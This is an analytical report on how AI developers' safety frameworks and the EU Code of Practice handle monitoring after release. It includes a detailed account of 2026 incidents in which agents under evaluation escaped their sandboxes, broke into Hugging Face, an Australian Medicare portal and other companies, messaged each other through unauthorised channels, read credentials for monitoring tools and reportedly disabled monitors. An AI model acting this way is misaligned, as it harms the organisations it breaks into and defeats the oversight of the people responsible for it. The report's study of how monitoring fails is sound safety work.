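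This is a problem for the 2025 framework, which lists reasoning "provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review" among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. The framework also relies on evidence of failure to prompt a new review of safeguards after release. A monitor that has stopped detecting bad behaviour produces fewer alerts, so a lack of alerts could mean either that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed the bad behaviour.

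OpenAI's monitoring also uses evidence beyond a model's written reasoning. Probes measure internal activity, reviewers see which tools an agent used, and network logs record where the agent connected, regardless of what it wrote. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. If it inserted a fixed set of such cases every week and published the share its monitors caught for each model, a fall in alerts would be much easier to interpret. OpenAI currently describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, so even this check happens mainly before release.

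### The move from release to training

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticized the older frameworks in September. According to NDTV Profit, he said they had been useful but focused mainly on deploying finished models, and that rapid progress now called for new tools for safe development. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is acceptably safe in a given setting. He added that OpenAI would continue its existing safety work before releases.

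His description of the frameworks is mostly fair. OpenAI's framework already covered some internal agents and required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber abilities, but nearly all of its procedure leads up to a decision about deployment.

There are good reasons for rules to apply before a model is finished. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the two OpenAI incidents disclosed in one week of July both involved internal models that the public never had. Developers often test versions without the usual refusals, and models increasingly write the code used to build their successors. An experiment that has been tampered with could do damage long before any release decision.

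OpenAI's guidelines for training, published on 29 September, cover alignment, containment and monitoring. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert system that can automatically pause a training run. The Indian Express notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

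OpenAI is still interested in release. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, it monitors some customers' agents, and the November account covers external deployment. But Altman's contrast between training and finished models leaves out the months in which people use a model. The old framework focused on the decision to release and the new safety cases focus on training, so OpenAI has mostly extended its attention to the period before release.

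One idea in the training guidelines, tracking a measure over time and acting if it gets too high, would work just as well after release. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds that block further progress. During training, it also tracks misalignment flags from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change the run. OpenAI has published no equivalent for models that customers are already using, although it changes those systems too, and some customers give them access to their email and files.

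## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and how independent reviewers rate the frameworks

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all promise some monitoring after release, but none commits to measuring a released model's behaviour at fixed intervals. Microsoft comes closest. It tests models at least every six months, but for what they can do rather than how they behave. Meta sets numerical limits for dishonesty and unsafe answers, but applies them before release. xAI also had a limit on dishonesty but has dropped it.

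### Google DeepMind: monitoring may prompt a review

Google DeepMind builds its policy around capability thresholds for severe harm, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automating AI research. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July.

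Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", the EU's term for monitoring after release. This monitoring includes information about incidents, but the company doesn't specify how often anyone must review that information or what finding would require action. Staff must send any material change to a safety case to the "appropriate governance function" for review, but the framework doesn't identify that body. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

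Google DeepMind also checks new versions of a released model, usually after a round of post-training and mainly for greater ability. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, which made the model flatter people without making it more capable, would pass this check. A change of instructions like the one behind Grok's failure that July wouldn't normally prompt the check, because it involves no training.

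The company expects evidence from development and testing, along with expert estimates, to let it "detect substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". That is doubtful for changes that happen after testing. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in March and 90% in June, the drop won't appear in the March results, so someone has to rerun the test or look at the traffic to find it.

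Google DeepMind already gives a model's refusal rate, combined with its resistance to jailbreaks, as an example of evidence that safeguards work. It could repeat those tests on the live system every week and reopen the safety case if the results got worse.

It may also consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. If the data suggest that attempts are rare, the safeguards don't have to be as strong. The quality of the monitoring therefore matters, because a monitor that missed most attempts would make them look rare.

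The firmest commitment to repeated assessment concerns models that might escape oversight. Google DeepMind will carry out "periodic" assessments of misalignment risk once a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. These assessments may consider the model's propensities, so they could include measuring how it actually behaves. But "periodic" could mean every month or every two years, and the only action the company commits to as a result is adding safeguards if it finds the risk from internal deployment unacceptable.

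Google also does monitoring outside the framework. Its update on AI responsibility (Google, 2026) describes "continuous post-launch monitoring" by automated systems and human reviewers. They study logs, ask for user feedback and follow social media to improve products and detect misuse. Staff may well notice a change in a model's behaviour this way, but the framework doesn't require Google to continue this monitoring.

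### Numerical limits at xAI and Meta

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework with quantitative thresholds for managing risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an article from the following weeks, quotes its threshold for dishonesty as "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that tests whether a model lies when a prompt pressures it to. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would meet this threshold, and so would one whose rate of lying had risen from 10% to 45% since its last update.

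The article also criticises how xAI applied the limit. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it said the MASK results weren't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This suggests that the model missed the target, which had no exception for coding models. The author reposted *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* a week later, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and noting that xAI hadn't replied.

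The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June promises "careful measurement of concerning model propensities" and gives deception and sycophancy as examples, so it now covers the kind of fault that GPT-4o showed. But it sets no numerical limit on any behaviour, so outsiders can no longer check a release against one. The old limit used MASK, which may have been the wrong test, but it let outsiders point to a release that seemed to break the rule.

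xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations after a model update, a serious incident or a change in use that materially increases risk. Its "appropriate post-market monitoring" may include user feedback, reporting forms, and searches of public forums, social media and known malware. Most of this depends on someone outside the company noticing a problem. In an earlier version, dated 31 December, xAI (2025) had itself pointed out that outside reports are less useful for AI models than for social networks, where other people can see what a user posts. For incidents, the company also lists real-time monitoring and automatic alerts when something breaches a threshold, but it doesn't publish the thresholds.

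Meta gives more numbers in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. As an example of what Meta would accept, it gives refusals or safe responses in at least 80% of cases on BioTIER, a benchmark of dangerous biology questions, and in at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. For models with certain advanced abilities, its examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

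These limits are loose. They allow up to 60% of responses to be unsafe when jailbreaks are used. If the MASK score is the share of tests in which the model doesn't lie, Meta would accept lies in up to 60% of them, which is more than xAI allowed. But Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may require a higher refusal rate where the risk is greater.

Even a stricter limit wouldn't replace a comparison over time. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 98% of the BioTIER questions at launch and 82% after an update. Its rate of unsafe answers has risen ninefold, from 2% to 18%, but the model still meets the criterion.

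Meta promises that once a model is in use, it will "continue to monitor for the efficacy of our mitigations" against chemical and biological misuse, but it doesn't specify how often or by what measure. It also promises to update the model's published safety report promptly if circumstances materially change the risk assessment, for example after a major incident. A model with only minor changes, such as small amounts of fine-tuning or new tools, keeps its earlier risk rating.

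Meta has good reason to do more, because one of the loss-of-control scenarios it lists is that "AI performance in testing environments consistently fails to predict deployment behavior". Meta tests for one possible cause, a model's ability to recognise an evaluation and adapt its answers. To learn whether its tests fail to predict behaviour, it would have to measure the same behaviour after release and compare the rates.

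Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it tracks how often attacks succeed in testing and monitors live traffic with automated systems "designed to spot unexpected issues". The same publication announced a safety report for Meta's Muse Spark model.

### Microsoft's six-monthly tests

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, is the only one of the four with a fixed testing interval shorter than a year. Microsoft tests its most advanced models at least every six months on general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft tests it for the dangerous abilities too. It repeats these deeper tests if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because people can now fine-tune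 it.

These tests could reveal that a new tool or extra training had made a model more capable, but not that it had become less honest or less likely to refuse. The results may also be hard to compare over time, because Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70% and has to replace them as models improve. Microsoft does require each benchmark to have enough prompts to account for random variation in a model's answers, which any repeated measurement would need.

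Microsoft also monitors for abuse "as appropriate" and is working on ways to study how well its safeguards perform in real use. In February it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but it has no thresholds for either yet. Its research on both dangers deals with tests run before deployment.

Amazon has published a framework too, which METR includes in its list of twelve. The table below compares the other four companies.

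| Company | Wording on the time after release | What it monitors | How often | Measure | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases and safeguards "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | Incidents and other information after release; misalignment risk for some models | No interval; misalignment assessments are "periodic" | None specified | New information may prompt an update; some gains in ability require a new assessment |
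| Meta | "Following deployment, we will continue to monitor for the efficacy of our mitigations" | How well safeguards work; malicious cyber use | No interval | None specified after release; example scores before release | A change that materially alters the risk assessment, such as a major incident |
| xAI | "conducts appropriate post-market monitoring" | Possibly user feedback, incident reports and public sources | No interval for monitoring; full risk assessment at least once a year | None specified | An update, a serious incident or riskier use may prompt new tests |
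| Microsoft | "will undergo leading indicator assessment at least every six months" | General abilities; abuse | At least every six months for abilities; no interval for abuse | General benchmarks | Frontier-level ability, or a material change in a deployed model's risk profile |

No company specifies both a measure of a released model's behaviour and how often it will take that measurement. A framework's wording also affects how strongly it binds the company in law. Even where the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something.

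### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the organisation SaferAI, describes a stricter promise, in which the developer would set paired thresholds for key risk indicators and key control indicators. A key risk indicator measures how much risk there is, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of dangerous requests it blocks. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the corresponding one.

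Suppose a developer expects 100 people a year to seriously try to build a weapon with its model, and estimates that one in 1,000 would succeed without safeguards. That gives 0.1 expected attacks a year. If the developer will accept at most 0.001, its safeguards have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Here the number of attempts is the risk indicator, and the share stopped is the control indicator.

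Now suppose monitoring after release finds 300 serious attempts a year. The model hasn't changed, but the safeguards must now stop about 99.7% of them. A developer that estimated both figures only before release would still be aiming for 99%. Real estimates would be far less certain, but the developer would still have to revise them as it learned more.

In the study's ideal framework, the developer would first define how much risk it will accept. It would set paired thresholds with a safety margin, and use a model of how the harm could happen to explain why meeting the control threshold keeps the risk acceptable. It would check the safeguards throughout the model's life, and pause development or deployment if they fell short. SaferAI's researchers say these continued checks are needed because safeguards may work less well in use than expected, and because attackers may find new methods even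 if the model's abilities stay the same.

Of the four companies in the table, Meta comes nearest to this. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category when given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and doesn't deploy it until it has completed harder tests. This is a fairly cautious risk indicator, because if all the challenges are equally difficult, a model needs to succeed in only about 13% of single attempts to reach the 75% threshold. Meta's refusal rates on BioTIER are control indicators, but the company doesn't explain why rates of 80% and 40% would keep the risk acceptable, and it doesn't promise to measure them again after release.

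Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are similar to risk indicators, slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the Critical Capability Level, the company may move the threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too sensitive, but the framework gives no values, so outsiders can't judge whether a move was justified.

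### What the reviewers found

SaferAI's researchers graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Only twelve companies had published frameworks at the time, so Amazon's was presumably among them. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of only 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best competitor on every criterion.

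| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk treatment includes safeguards as well as monitoring the indicators against preset thresholds, so 21% isn't a grade for monitoring alone. The four ceilings average 54%, the same as the overall ceiling, which suggests that each area counts for a quarter of the total. If so, a company could in principle score more than 75% without promising any monitoring. A good overall score would therefore be weak evidence that a company had committed to monitoring its models after release.

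Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A fixed probe set would also miss such risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The researchers also warn that several companies judge their own risk relative to what competitors offer, which could weaken standards across the industry. Google DeepMind still does this to some extent. It may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because a model may do little extra harm if the same help is already freely available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

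The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies more broadly, including on their technical research, transparency and governance. Anthropic came first again and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

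METR's survey describes the frameworks without scoring them, and the *International AI Safety Report* mostly does the same. METR's list of elements common to the frameworks leaves out monitoring after release, which Ziosi and colleagues found in most risk-management standards. SaferAI reached a compatible conclusion by grading individual commitments. The two findings support each other but aren't fully independent, because METR and SaferAI both worked largely from the same company documents.

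### How far to trust the ratings

A careful company can still get a low score. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that their assessment covers whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. Google's log reviews and Meta's live-traffic monitors would earn little credit in a review of the frameworks alone, because the companies describe them elsewhere. Conversely, xAI's limit on dishonesty looked like a firm commitment on paper, but the company seems to have released a model that exceeded it.

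The documents are still worth grading because outsiders can rarely inspect what a company does, and a company can quietly stop doing something it never promised.

A more serious objection is to the standards themselves, which SaferAI adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Airlines have decades of data on engine failures, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so a precise limit on acceptable risk could be little more than a guess. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

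Companies defend their vaguer wording for similar reasons, though they aren't replying directly to the study. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while risk assessment methods are still developing. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis for the same reason.

This defence is reasonable for estimates of catastrophic risk, but much weaker for monitoring. Companies with popular chatbots have plenty of data on how their models answer, and they can count refusals on a fixed set of questions without estimating how likely an attack is. Someone still has to decide how large a drop in refusals should prompt action, but Meta has already published example figures for a similar pre-release decision.

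The peer ceiling is also a partial answer to the charge that SaferAI asks too much, because each commitment that counts towards it already appeared in at least one company's framework. It doesn't show that any one company has the resources to carry out all of them, and copying a commitment from a competitor's framework is much easier than carrying it out.

The ratings are also out of date. All four frameworks in the table are newer than SaferAI's study, and METR's survey used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each. The other eight companies apparently got nothing. Meta has since put its Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of the process, so it would probably score higher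 now.

Other changes are harder to grade. Meta now publishes a change log, which makes weakened commitments easier to spot. The log shows that the required response to the highest risk level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also lowered the threshold for that level, mainly by asking whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore reach the highest level, but Meta can continue developing them if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

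## How long developers took to notice what their agents had done in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these incidents have dates, so they can be compared by detection delay, the time between an event and the developer learning of it. The delays ranged from 15 minutes to about three months.

All the agents in the table were in training or evaluation, so the cases are only indirectly relevant to monitoring after release.

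| Case | Status of the model | Event | Developer learned of it | Who noticed first | Authorities learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | In evaluation | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days), after earlier warning signs | Hugging Face | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent on Australia's Medicare portal | In evaluation | 18 June | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | OpenAI, searching old records | 10 September | Late September |
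| Anthropic's three intrusions | In evaluation | From April | 24 July (12 to 16 weeks for the earliest) | Anthropic, searching old records | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | In evaluation | May | Late July (7 to 13 weeks) | Irregular, an outside testing firm | Date unclear | 18 September |
| OpenAI's training run | In training | 20 September | Same day (15 minutes) | OpenAI's monitors | Unclear | Late September |

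### Nine days at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with their safeguards reduced for the test. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, largely to find the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of this activity.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to 11–13 July. Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security alert on 19 July that led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity. The staff connected it to Hugging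 Face the next day.

OpenAI took nine days to notice the breach itself, but its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged related activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed what it found and later restarted the tests. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

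Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and OpenAI understanding what it had seen. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. A company could report a very short detection delay for the May activity and still have failed to stop the July breach. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

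Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that once the agents were out, they did much of their work within 13 hours. Someone who read the logs once a day might not have found the intrusion until most of it was over.

OpenAI ran misalignment monitors on many frontier training runs, but not on these evaluations. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, and that the tests sometimes produced data faster than employees could follow.

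Developers have to turn off refusals and blocking filters for a capability test, but they can still use a monitor that only reads the records. In a hacking test, an alarm for hacking would go off constantly because the agents are supposed to attack something. But an alarm for any contact between a supposedly offline test and the outside world should go off much less often.

OpenAI also found in retrospect that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment and communicated with one another without authorisation. Nobody had measured this trend at the time. In some cases the training had rewarded unintended methods. Counting these behaviours every week, as continuous behavioural measurement requires, might have given OpenAI a reason to intervene before the evaluations began. Weekly counts might also have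 missed some of the increase, since OpenAI ran the monitors for this analysis with the benefit of hindsight.

### Old records, searched late

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found signs of internet access on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified intrusions into three organisations, and it notified them on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

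The search took about a day, but the earliest evidence had been available since April. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. A fairly simple monitor might have been enough, because in the four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and continued anyway.

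The intrusions occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. When an event is this rare and serious, it makes more sense to search every record than to sample, even if that means checking many false alarms.

OpenAI's Medicare case arose during a much larger search, an evaluation in which its research team asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. An agent got past blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

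Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date on which the agent first got in. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days by Australian dates.

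Roughly eight of those twelve weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would cover only the last four. OpenAI attributed those four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, especially after a search of that size, but Anthropic notified the organisations three days after identifying its intrusions.

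OpenAI also sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, which the agency checked once a day. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. A call to a named official would probably have saved several days. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, Sam Altman later acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

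Google learned of its incidents from an outside firm, Irregular, which was running a cybersecurity test of Gemini in May when the model broke into three companies. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google said it had notified the three companies and federal authorities.

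Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* summarises Google's two reasons for not telling the public: the break-ins had caused no harm, and Gemini had stopped by itself once it identified the systems as real. Google therefore didn't regard the break-ins as misalignment, and it compared the episode with a bug bounty.

Gemini did stop, which is mildly reassuring, and Anthropic's newest model also stopped in one of its three incidents. But Google apparently didn't know for about two months that anything had gone wrong. The comparison with a bug bounty is also weak, because a company that offers one invites people to look for flaws, and Google says Gemini reached these companies by mistake.

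These discoveries were probably connected. OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face published news of the attack, and Anthropic started its review because of that disclosure. Anthropic then told Irregular, also its testing partner, on 27 July. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, and reports that the same faults were behind Google's case and others. By 12 August, OpenAI had found the Medicare incident by searching its old runs. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, some of the other intrusions might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

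### The replay test and the September run

By October OpenAI had a much larger monitoring system, which it tested by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to interrupt them.

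OpenAI is a little unclear about which escape it means. In its August timeline, the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, at least two days before the breach, so the company may be counting from a later point. Diario TI notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

Replaying a known incident is a sensible first check, because a miss would have shown OpenAI that its monitors weren't ready. But catching the incident is much weaker evidence than it may seem, because the company knew what it was looking for. OpenAI had deliberately improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved for its August investigation. If the October monitors inherited those improvements, the replay mainly shows that they can recognise a case that helped shape them. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of misconduct would be a harder test.

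Unlike a recording, a live agent might also notice a monitor and try to avoid it or switch it off. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had been able to read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The Decoder relays a report that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests.

A replay also doesn't show what people would have done with the alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. In live use, they would have had to pick out the important alert from the false ones. The timing could have delayed their response too, because the breach began on a Saturday and, under the arrangements OpenAI described in October, staff receive urgent alerts from evaluations during working hours.

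Finally, this is only one incident, and a monitor that catches one incident in five would pass a single test 20% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of some class of incidents, OpenAI would need to test it on about 59 independent examples that weren't used to build it, and the monitor would have to catch every one. In the best version of this test, outsiders would plant simulated incidents in live traffic without warning the staff on duty.

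The September training run was closer to such a test, because nobody had planned it. A model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today reported that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

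This was a large improvement on July. Eighteen minutes is far shorter than the 13 hours in which the July agents did much of their work, and the alert led to action. But this is one success, and it involved unauthorised internet access, which OpenAI had good reason to watch for after the summer.

It is also too early to conclude that detection delays in general have fallen from months to minutes, because people can only count incidents that someone has discovered, and quick discoveries become public first. If another agent had broken into a government system on 20 September and OpenAI had taken as long as in the Medicare case, the authorities wouldn't have heard about it until 12 December. The true average delay for the spring and summer could also be longer than the table indicates, because the table leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

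### Before and after release

The incidents are poor evidence of how often released models break into other people's systems. Developers had removed safeguards that customers' versions normally have, and in most cases they had told the model to attack something. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases.

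Both claims come from the companies. They are plausible, but they don't make the problem negligible at scale. If safeguards reduced the rate of a dangerous action from one in 10,000 sessions to one in a million, a service with 10 million agent sessions a day would still have about ten cases every day.

The Medicare case is probably the most relevant to released models, because a customer could easily ask an agent for something as ordinary as figures on government spending on medicine. When GPT-4o flattered people and Grok praised Hitler, users saw the replies and complained within hours or days. A customer using an agent may see only the result, not how the agent obtained it, and the organisation whose systems it accessed may not notice either. Unless the developer monitors what its agents do, detection delays for released agents could therefore be much closer to those in the table than to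 those for chatbots.

Developers may also be unable to search customers' traffic for old incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic found such incidents this year because they had kept the records of their own tests. If a customer's contract forbids the developer to retain data, there may be nothing left to search two months later. The developer then has to catch the problem while the agent is working, or wait for the customer or the victim to report it.

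## What the EU Code of Practice requires after release

EU law requires developers of the most capable models to keep managing the risks after release, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice, which many of the largest developers have signed, sets out one way to do this. Signatories must monitor their released models and usually have to send regulators an updated risk report at least every six months. But they can follow the wording of the Code without measuring how often a model misbehaves.

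### From Article 55 to the Code

The duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act and apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, track and report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. These include risks from a model's "use" as well as its development, so the duty continues after release. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

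Article 55 doesn't specify how often a developer must do any of this. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail in ten commitments, divided into numbered measures.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But under the Code, following it isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory has a strong argument that it complies but no guarantee that regulators will agree. *Article 55* requires developers that don't sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

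The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

Article 72 of the Act sets a separate duty, also called post-market monitoring, for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. If a company builds a CV sorter on a general-purpose model, the company has the Article 72 duty for the sorter, and the model's developer has the Article 55 duty for the model. If an update made the model rank older applicants lower, the company might see it in its performance data before the developer noticed. But a general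 chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because many people use it, so Article 72 doesn't fill the gaps in the Code.

### Testing and monitoring a released model

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess systemic risks "continuously" throughout a model's life, partly by running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose themselves. These could be dates, a certain amount of extra training, wider user access or a new tool. A developer that tested every Monday would measure the model's behaviour almost continuously, but if it tested only when training compute doubled, it might never test a released model again. Each developer must describe and justify its choice in its framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted.

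Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, requires signatories to gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are things like the tools the model can use. Read literally, the "and/or" would allow a developer to study what its model can do and what harm it has caused without studying how often it misbehaves.

Signatories must also "take into account" eleven example methods. Five depend on other people coming forward: user feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and talks with affected groups. Two are mainly ways of finding misuse. The other four could reveal how the model itself behaves: community-run evaluations, support for outside research, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and monitoring of things outsiders can't see, such as a hidden chain of thought. Signatories don't have to use any of the eleven, and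 the list doesn't include running the same tests at fixed intervals.

Measure 3.5 is stricter than the company frameworks in requiring a developer that builds its own products on a model to monitor the model as part of those products. Testing the model alone wouldn't be enough for ChatGPT or xAI's @grok account. The July 2025 failure appeared in the @grok account but didn't affect xAI's other services.

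It is less clear whether the Code would cover the behaviour in those incidents. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including public mental health and hateful content, but they only have to manage those they identify as systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that flattery does not qualify because much weaker chatbots can do it too.

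Under the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

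This access would let outsiders run a probe set every week, which is an improvement because many developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking. But evaluators get access only to the model and not to customers' conversations, so they still couldn't see how it behaves in ordinary use. An "adequate" number of evaluators could also mean two or twenty.

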